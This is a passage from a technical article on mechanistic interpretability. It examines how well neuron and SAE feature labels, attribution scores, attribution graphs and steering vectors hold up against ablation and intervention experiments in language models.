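| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the right verb tense; name the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Make the verb agree; make the pronoun agree |

Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer to all of it. They chose the groups at random, by the GPT-4 scores of descriptions that matched the concept, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test texts. They measured the success rate as the share of 256 text pairs for which the edited model gave the answer expected from the source text.

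The groups chosen by activation had by far the highest success rates. Those chosen by description did about as well as random groups on most tasks. They did better than random on numbers, but still far worse than the groups chosen by activation.

Swapping larger groups of neurons raised success rates. Swapping all the neurons in a layer affected every task, most strongly in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, a strong effect required swapping several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept, about 1,280 out of 6,400, accounted for 80% of the effect. Swapping a single neuron was not enough for any task tested.

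### A wrong description or a concept spread over many neurons

A neuron may fail this test because its description is wrong, or because it is one of many neurons that carry the concept together. Suppose the model prefers 2024 to 2001 by 10 logits, and 1,000 neurons contribute 0.01 each to that lead. Swapping one neuron changes its contribution from +0.01 to −0.01, which reduces the lead to 9.98. The model's answer stays the same, so the swap counts as a complete failure in the success rate, even though measuring the logits would show a tiny effect in the right direction. Swapping more than 500 of the neurons would change the answer.

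The results fit this picture, since large groups of neurons succeeded where single neurons didn't. Shone and Dunlap later found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which also supports it. A single neuron's failure therefore refutes the claim that the neuron controls the answer by itself, but not the claim that it fires on years.

Any failed description could be excused by saying that the concept is spread across neurons. If the descriptions correctly identify which neurons carry a concept, though, a group chosen by description should still do better than a random group of the same size. For concepts other than numbers, it mostly didn't. This is evidence against using the descriptions to find where a model handles a concept, for instance when deciding which neurons to edit.

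The design put the descriptions at a disadvantage in two ways. The activation-based ranking used the test texts themselves. The description-based ranking relied on GPT-4's noisy scores, so a correct description could have ranked low by chance.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues also suggests that the information is widespread. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, to predict whether a description applies to a text. The probe used either neurons with similar descriptions or neurons chosen at random.

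| Neurons in the probe | F1, similar descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A probe on sixteen random neurons did almost as well as one on sixteen chosen neurons. This shows that many neurons carry some information about a concept missing from their descriptions. We can't tell from this result which neurons matter for the output, because a probe can read information that the model never uses.

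### Writing texts from a label

Several later studies also have a language model write texts from a unit's label, then check whether the unit fires on them. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early version from 2023, called Summarize and Score, which measures how many standard deviations a unit's activation rises on these texts. On artificial units with known descriptions, the method recovered the right description 88% of the time.

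*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict version of this test to SAE features. A language model writes ten sentences from a feature's label, and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature above half the feature's recorded maximum. The paper compared labels from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, with labels from its own model, also called SAEExplainer. The table gives the percentage of successful sentences, averaged over 300 features per layer.

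| Model and layer | Default labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

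These figures aren't comparable with the 0.64 for GPT-2's neurons, because that test counted any activation above zero. In a looser test, a label passes if the texts written from it activate the feature more, on average, than neutral texts do. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 63% of the default labels and 77% of SAEExplainer's labels passed this test.

SAEExplainer takes a feature's direction and proposes labels. During training, another model wrote texts from each proposed label, and SAEExplainer learned to prefer the labels whose texts activated the feature most strongly. This corrects labels that are much too broad. For one feature, the default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a sentence written from it did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and several of its components. A sentence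 written from that label produced an activation of 136, above the recorded maximum of 81. But the sentence was packed with terms from the label, so the result doesn't show which terms are needed to activate the feature.

Rewarding strong activation also favours labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" and on "Google". The label "2000" passes every test that starts from the label, because the neuron fires on every sentence a model writes to match it. Only a test that starts from the neuron's firings, like Huang and colleagues' second test set, shows that the label omits "Google". He and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between maximising activation and capturing a feature's broader meaning.

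When a feature doesn't fire on a text written from its label, the label may be wrong, or the feature may be missing cases it should fire on. The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by generating new texts that resemble examples the feature fired on, without using a label. In a preliminary trial, adding written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

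In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. These averages include only features that fired fairly often and still fired on shortened examples. That requirement excluded 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and up to 79% in the largest, so the averages may not represent the excluded features.

Other new methods don't check activations. Meng, Guo and colleagues (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026) also trained a model to write labels from a feature's direction, but scored it by how often its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. On features sampled from the whole SAE, the best agreement was 52.3% on one test set and 56.1% on a stricter one. Meng and colleagues note that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct. Neuronpedia's labels come from top examples, so a model could agree with them by repeating their mistakes.

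A label can pass all these firing tests and still reveal little about how the feature affects the model's output. To test this, He and colleagues also used Gur-Arieh and colleagues' steering test, in which a judge picks which of three sets of texts matches the label. With the four kinds of label in the table, the judge picked the right set 69–77% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 33–40% of the time in layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, barely better than guessing.

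## Attribution scores compared with ablation

When Huang and colleagues swapped a single neuron's value and the model's answer stayed the same, the neuron might have been irrelevant or one of many that jointly produce the answer. Ablation results can be ambiguous in the same way. Ablation is also slow, because each feature at each token needs its own run of the model. Researchers therefore often use attribution, which estimates the effects of all these ablations from one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients.

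### A slope in place of a removal

Let y be the output of interest, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Removing feature i subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activations x, so ablation measures

y(x) − y(x − fᵢdᵢ)

This is the drop in y, so it is positive when the feature was raising y. (The tables of invented French texts showed the change in y, which has the opposite sign.)

The gradient ∇y lists how fast y changes as each number in x changes. Its dot product with the feature's direction, dᵢ · ∇y, is the slope of y along that direction. Attribution assumes that this slope stays the same all the way down to zero activation:

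attribution = fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇y)

With an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5, the attribution is 2.

Ablation gives the activation times the average slope of y between the activation's current value and zero, whereas attribution uses only the slope at the current value. The two are equal if y changes along a straight line as the feature shrinks. That is nearly true in a one-layer model, which is why the logit weights of the Arabic-script feature predicted its ablations well. If y were the square of the activation, an activation of 3 would have a slope of 6 and an attribution of 18, but removing the feature would lower y by only 9. A method called integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the current value and zero, but it requires more passes through the model.

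### Two features that do the same job

Suppose the output depends on two features, a and b, through

y = min(1, a + b)

and both have an activation of 1. The sum is 2, but y can't exceed 1.

| Removed | a | b | y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who ablates the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the whole output. Attribution has the same problem, because the output is flat at a + b = 2, so both slopes and both attributions are zero. The sum of the attributions is therefore also zero, although ablating both features lowers the output by 1.

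Attribution can also miss an effect that a single ablation would find. If b were 0.5, removing a would lower y from 1 to 0.5, but a's attribution would again be zero because y is still flat at a + b = 1.5.

A null result from ablation means that the output didn't need the feature while everything else was in place, but the feature may still have played a role. A researcher who attributes the null result to redundancy should be able to name the other feature that compensated and show that removing both changes the output.

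### Later layers that compensate

In the example above, b was already active, but in a real network a later component can also change in response to an ablation. Suppose b is a later component that supplies whatever a leaves missing, so that b = 1 − a, and y = a + b. If a is 0.8, removing it raises b from 0.2 to 1, and y stays at 1. If the researcher removes a but holds b at 0.2, y falls to 0.2, which shows that a was contributing 0.8.

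*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when language models were recalling facts, ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. The models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is ablated on ordinary text. They first calculated each head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct next token's logit without passing through any later component. They then replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measured how much the logit changed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up about 0.3, which they call self-repair.

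Across a million tokens, many attention heads in Pythia-1B had smaller ablation effects than direct effects. But the amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model predicted the correct token better with the head ablated. So researchers can't correct ablation results by assuming the model always repairs a fixed share of the damage, such as 70%. They have to check on each example whether repair hid an effect.

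Part of the repair comes from the rescaling in layer normalisation, not from any component taking over. The model divides its running summary by a number S that is proportional to the summary's size. Removing a head usually makes the summary smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains gets larger. With no other changes, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

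Suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27, so a 2% difference in scaling offsets nearly half the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. They trace another part to small sets of neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt.

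### Zero, the mean or a value from another input

Ablation usually means setting a feature to zero, but a researcher can put any value r in its place. The first-order estimate of the change in y is then

(r − fᵢ)(dᵢ · ∇y)

Suppose a feature has activation 6 on the current text, averages 4 across many texts and has activation 1 on one other text. With a slope of 0.5, the choice of r gives these estimates:

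| Replacement | r | Estimated change in y | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | Does the output depend on the feature being active at all? |
| Mean | 4 | −1 | Does it depend on how this text differs from a typical one? |
| Value from the other text | 1 | −2.5 | Does it depend on what distinguishes these two texts? |

If a feature is always active at about the same level, setting it to zero can have a large effect while setting it to its mean has none, and both results are valid. For SAE features, the two tests often give similar results because most features are inactive on most tokens. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 when it does, has a mean of 0.05 across all tokens. On a token where the feature is inactive, zeroing it changes nothing, but setting it to its mean adds a small activation.

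The difference is larger for attention heads, whose output is rarely near zero. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had directly supported that token. Only the rescaling after that head could compensate. For another head, on the tokens it helped most, the rescaling amplified the remaining logits in 100% of cases after zeroing the head's output, 99% after replacing it with its mean and 91% after replacing it with the head's output from another text.

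Replacing a feature's value with its value from a random text changes everything the feature responds to. Using a matched text instead, as Huang and colleagues did with years, can isolate one property.

Some researchers set features to negative values instead of zero. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) often had to do this to change the model's answer, and they suspected that their edits captured only part of each mechanism. In the example with min(1, a + b), setting a to −1 lowers y to 0, which reveals that a affects y even though setting a to 0 did not change it. But an SAE feature is never negative unless someone edits it, so this test shows that pushing against the feature's direction can change the output, without showing that the output needed the feature.

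### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Attribution is useful only if it predicts the effects of ablation in models where nobody knows the formula for y. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested this on two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot model, using a middle-layer SAE with about a million features. They ablated every active feature at every token and compared the effects with the attribution scores.

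In one prompt, John wants to be alone, and the text ends with "John feels". The output measure was the logit for "sad" minus the logit for "happy". Both methods ranked the same two features highest, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The correct completion of the other prompt was the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the measure was the logit for "Sacramento" minus the logit for "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five ranked highest by attribution, in a slightly different order.

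A feature's activation strength was a poor guide to its ablation effect compared with its attribution score. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions. Over the two prompts, the correlation with ablation was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

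The researchers also checked whether these features respond to Kobe Bryant in general or help with this question. They asked the model for his team's biggest rival (Boston). The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses them to find the state.

This is good evidence for the ranking, but it comes from only two prompts, and the researchers call the Kobe Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison tokens, the top features sometimes concerned trivia questions or places in general. The measured effect depends on the comparison token. A feature that raised the logits of all state capitals equally would score zero on "Sacramento" minus "Albany", even if it helped the model answer with a capital. The correlation also ignores scale, so it can't show whether the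 attribution scores are the right size.

### Scores from a probe instead of the model

Taking a gradient requires running the model backwards from its output. Many researchers use a simpler method and choose features whose activations rise and fall with the behaviour of interest. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested how well scores based on this correlation predict the effect of changing a feature.

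In an extreme case, two features always fire together with equal strength, and the model uses only the second one. A straight line fitted to the data predicts the output perfectly from the first feature, with a slope of 1. But changing the first feature alone does nothing, so its attribution is 0. As with the doctor and male labels, more of the same text wouldn't reveal that the first feature has no effect.

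Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. They selected features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. For each feature, they fitted a probe, a straight line that predicts the log-probability of the right answer from the feature's activation at the last token. The line's slope is the predicted change in log-probability when the activation increases by one unit.

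The probe's slopes were far too steep. For features chosen by a statistical importance test, the typical attribution was 2.8–4.6% of the probe's slope, so the probe overstated the effect by a factor of roughly 20 to 35. For features chosen because their slopes were large, the probe typically overstated the effect of actual small steering steps by a factor of about 130 to 400, while attribution matched that effect almost exactly. Each slope came from at most eleven prompts, which makes the slopes noisy, but the conclusion held up in the study's checks on sampling noise.

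Probes also missed effects. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted practically no change for about a third of the selected features (29–37%), although their attributions were not negligible. Almost all of these features fired only earlier in the prompt, and the probe used only the last token. In Llama, this happened with only 4% of the selected features, but there were just 23 selected features in total.

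When the researchers ablated features one at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had an effect. The probe was correct in 17–35% of them. This is lower than guessing would give, partly because the study counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and many of the probe's errors were predictions of zero rather than of the opposite direction.

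In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the importance test ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

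Attribution is also accurate only over a limited range of steering strengths. When the researchers steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that amount, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the attribution by more than half for most features. Anthropic's steering demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet often used that strength, so an estimate based on small changes is a poor guide to their effects.

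### SHAP scores for single sentences and for averages

Another way to deal with redundancy is to split the credit between features. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, does this with a rule from game theory. It scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. In the example y = min(1, a + b), whichever feature is added first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half the orders, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to the full effect of 1, but neither matches the effect of removing one feature alone, which is 0.

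Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP with interventions in GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using SAE features at the last token. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction. For the interventions, they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

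The main comparison was between a feature's score on one sentence and its average score over 2,000 sentences. Many features with high average scores are inactive on any given sentence, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. When these features are included, the single-sentence scores seem much better at predicting the size of an ablation's effect, with a correlation of 0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe. The table gives the mean correlations over 100 sentences for active features only.

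| Probe | Property of the ablation effect | Single-sentence SHAP | Average SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Size | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The single-sentence scores no longer predict size better than the averages for the linear probe, and they predict it worse for the neural network. They still predict direction better, but they are hardly accurate, and their advantage comes mainly from the averages' tendency to predict the wrong direction.

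Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, but the way they average makes this almost inevitable with the linear probe. A feature's SHAP score is its weight in the probe times the difference between its activation and its average activation on a background sample. If the weight is 2 and the background average is 3, activations of 5 and 1 get scores of +4 and −4, which average to zero. The background sentences come from the same dataset as the test sentences, so over many sentences the scores nearly cancel, and the sign of their average depends largely on which sentences were in the samples. The probe's weight is also a single number per feature, yet it predicted the direction of steering effects with a correlation of 0.41. So the result counts against averaging signed SHAP scores, but not against every score that ignores the individual sentence.

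A second experiment tested SHAP on changes with a known cause. In 100 pairs of sentences, the researchers either added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that expressed the feeling. They then measured how well SHAP identified the features whose activations had changed, using AUROC, the chance that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

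Their explanation is that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too slight to detect. They also ran the ablations on the edited sentence, which may matter. A feature that the deleted word had activated may be inactive there, and then zeroing it has no effect. Ablating features in the original sentence makes more sense for studying what a deleted word was doing.

On the neural network probe, scores from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated fairly well with one another (0.42 to 0.80), but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of steering effects. This doesn't contradict the 0.81 correlation from Claude 3 Sonnet, where the gradient came from the same output that the ablation changed. The scores here explain a probe's output for a review, while the interventions change which word GPT-2 would write next, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other.

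### Making attribution exact by freezing the model

Ameisen and colleagues instead built a version of the model in which the straight-line assumption holds. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what a layer's neurons will output from the layer's input, and used its features in place of the neurons. For each prompt, they added the transcoder's error back as a fixed correction. They also froze two quantities at their values on that prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the numbers the model divides by when it rescales activations.

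With these parts frozen, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, plus fixed terms for the tokens and the corrections. Each contribution is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (weight between the two)

If an earlier feature has activation 3 and the weight is 0.4, it contributes exactly 1.2. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, so a reader can trace an answer back to the prompt.

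The arithmetic is exact for the frozen replacement, but the real model may work differently, so the graph is a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the real model. For the sum 36 + 59, a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. The researchers warn against reading much into details such as which wrong digit appears. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

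They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts with a smaller, 18-layer model, ablating every feature in the graphs and measuring the effects on downstream features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72. This compares only the sizes of the effects, so a graph could do well while getting the direction of some effects wrong. In another test, they made the same small changes in the replacement model and the real model. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

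Some of the agreement between attribution scores and interventions comes from the experimental design. The researchers froze the attention patterns during the interventions as well as during attribution, which makes a direct arrow between two features almost certain to pass. The real test is whether the change then spreads correctly to later features. They also usually chose the range of layers where an edit had the largest effect, which made them more likely to find one.

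Freezing parts of the model also means that the graph can't explain what those parts do. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to features that fire on text after a "B", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step happened in the frozen attention patterns. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity affects the output. For example, the same team found that features for well-known people switch off "can't answer" features, and whether the model answers depends on those features staying off.

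### Features just above and below a cutoff

An ablation can also change which features are active in the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay selected after an intervention.

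Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score from 3.0 to 2.8 and doesn't change the others, so the SAE now keeps the third feature instead of the second.

| Feature | Activation before | Standard prediction | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (score stays at 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
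| B (score falls from 3.0 to 2.8) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| C (score stays at 2.9) | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The graph predicts the scores perfectly and still gets the activations badly wrong, because B and C have changed places.

On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74–89% of cases. On the pair Li studied most, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. Applying the selection rule again to the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121.

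The new method predicted features better than the standard one but predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 logits with the new method, 0.146 with the standard one, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When B and C swap places, the SAE's reconstruction jumps even though the model's activations have barely moved. Normally a change in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the jump, but Li's test held that part fixed, so the jump remained.

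When a feature switches on or off after an ablation, the switch may reflect the SAE's selection rule more than any change in the model. The problem is much smaller in SAEs that don't fix the number of active features. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Li's measurements don't cover the rule used in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, which gives each feature its own threshold.

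Li also compared graphs from SAEs trained on the same model with different random starting points. The SAEs' features don't match one to one, so Li rewrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features from another and used this translation to rebuild the first SAE's graph from the second's. When the second graph kept all its features, the translation recovered 85% of the first, measured by the squared sizes of its entries. When it kept only the features selected in its own SAE, the figure fell to 47%. Restoring the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. So when a connection appears in only one graph, it is worth checking whether the missing feature scored just below the cutoff.

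## Steering vectors that work on average and fail on single examples

Averaging attribution scores over many sentences can hide whether a feature's effect on any one of them is positive or negative. The same problem arises with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more likely, such as honesty or a preference for quick rewards. Researchers have usually reported a vector's average effect, and have often taken a good average as evidence that the vector represents the behaviour.

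### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from questions with two possible answers. One dataset about short-sightedness asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer appended and once with the other letter, and records the activations at that letter in one layer. The steering vector is the mean difference:

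v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ⁺ is the list of activations for question i with the answer that matches the behaviour, and aᵢ⁻ is the list with the other answer. For example, if a layer had two neurons and three questions gave differences of (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −2), v would be (2, 0). The researcher steers the model by adding λv to the activations at the same layer on new questions, where λ sets the strength.

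The usual measure of success is m, the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. The effect of steering on one question is m with steering minus m without it.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and moving along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. If this is true, the paired differences all contain the behaviour's direction, while everything else about the questions varies and mostly cancels in the average. When the averaged vector works on new questions, its success therefore seems to confirm the hypothesis.

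But the mean difference can work on average and still fail on some questions. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that it is the single vector that brings the aᵢ⁻ closest to the aᵢ⁺ in average squared distance. They also note that this guarantees nothing about an individual sample. If two questions had differences of (4, 0) and (−2, 0), the mean would be (1, 0), which moves the second question's activations in the wrong direction. The theorem also doesn't cover what later layers do with the activations.

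### Ten prompts with a positive mean

Suppose a researcher tests the short-sightedness vector on ten prompts and gets these invented results:

| Prompts | Letter of the short-sighted answer | Effect on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | B | +1.2 |
| 6 | A | +1.2 |
| 7–10 | A | −0.8 |

The vector's effect is +1.2 on six prompts and −0.8 on four, so its mean effect is (6 × 1.2 − 4 × 0.8) / 10 = +0.4. The claim that this vector makes the model more short-sighted is therefore wrong on four of the ten prompts. If a different vector had an effect of +0.4 on every prompt, its mean would be the same, but the claim would be correct on all ten.

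Collecting more prompts doesn't fix this. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.03, so the average effect would be beyond doubt. But the claim would still be false for 400 of the prompts.

Steering raises short-sightedness on average here, even if it fails on some prompts. But saying that this direction represents short-sightedness suggests that steering should have the same kind of effect on each prompt, which the mean can't be used to check.

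### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study single inputs systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each input, they measured m at seven strengths from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

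For every behaviour, some inputs had negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half did. In some datasets, including the one on short-sighted rewards, the slopes formed two clusters instead of scattering around one typical value, and sometimes every slope in one cluster was negative.

The answer format explained part of the variation between examples. Tan and colleagues had made A the matching answer in half the examples and B in the other half, so a direction for the letter itself should cancel out of v. Even so, many vectors worked much better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, vectors tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes". These factors explained a large share of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

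The ten invented prompts show the same pattern. The mean effect is +1.2 when the short-sighted answer is B and −0.4 when it is A. Half the sum of these means, 0.4, is the effect common to both letters. Half their difference, 0.8, is the part that depends on the letter, so the letter matters twice as much as the behaviour the vector is named after.

These results cover only multiple-choice tests, and a negative slope doesn't mean that the model changed its answer. If m starts at 3 and the effect is −0.8, the model still chooses the matching answer. The share of wrong-way inputs also counts tiny negative slopes the same as large ones.

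A year later, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. Using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection, they built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer letter. They made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 new ones.

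All seven types raised m on average, and none clearly beat the others. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of all samples moved the wrong way. The share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which covers this work at greater length, the six most steerable datasets had large mean effects of 2.12 to 3.15 logits, but 9.5% to 22.5% of their samples still moved the wrong way.

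These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because Braun and colleagues counted a sample as wrong if m fell at λ = 1, without fitting a slope. The two measures can disagree. For example, if m is −2.0 at λ = −1, 0 at λ = 0 and −0.2 at λ = 1, the fitted slope is +0.9, but steering at λ = 1 lowers m from 0 to −0.2.

### What predicts the failures

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs in the training activations. One was disagreement between the individual differences aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, which they measured by the cosine similarity of each difference with v. The other was poor separation between the two groups of activations along v:

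d′ = (distance between the group means) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

If the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Datasets with high agreement or high d′ had larger effects and fewer samples that moved in the wrong direction. Both measures help a researcher decide which vectors to distrust, but neither identifies the inputs on which a vector will fail.

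*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative activations explained almost none of the variation in steering success (R² = 0.002). This and the result on separation could both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because the paper used raw distance, while d′ divides distance by the spread. For example, means 10 apart with a standard deviation of 10 give a d′ of only 1.

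Vectors that separate the two groups well can still push the model the opposite way on average. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such cases from a study of vectors for single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, covering five concepts including truthfulness and refusal. One vector for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect separation, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

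Torop and colleagues searched for such vectors and kept three for each combination of model and concept, so their 45 examples don't show how common the reversal is. They also estimated each vector's sign from its effect on later heads and flipped the ones that seemed reversed, which improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on written answers instead of letters. The study generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models (Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B), using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A judge model labelled each response as a success, too weakly steered to show the concept, or too strongly steered to answer the prompt coherently. Mean-difference vectors succeeded 16–22% of the time. These rates include strengths that were clearly too low or too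 high, so a well-chosen strength would do better, but the right strength varied a lot between concepts and somewhat between prompts.

Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's activations on the first few tokens, with and without steering. Its F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 for concepts seen in training and 0.72 for new ones, so the failures follow a pattern. The classifier can't predict a failure from the vector alone, because it needs activations from the first few tokens the steered model generates.

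Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that nobody can make that prediction reliably for a single sample, although the overall trend is predictable. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and pushing towards one concept also pushes on others. Whether those other concepts help or hinder the steering depends on the mix of concepts in the input. Gao and colleagues support this account with experiments on 100 concepts. It is compatible with the classifier's success, because the classifier uses information about how the model has begun to respond to the input.

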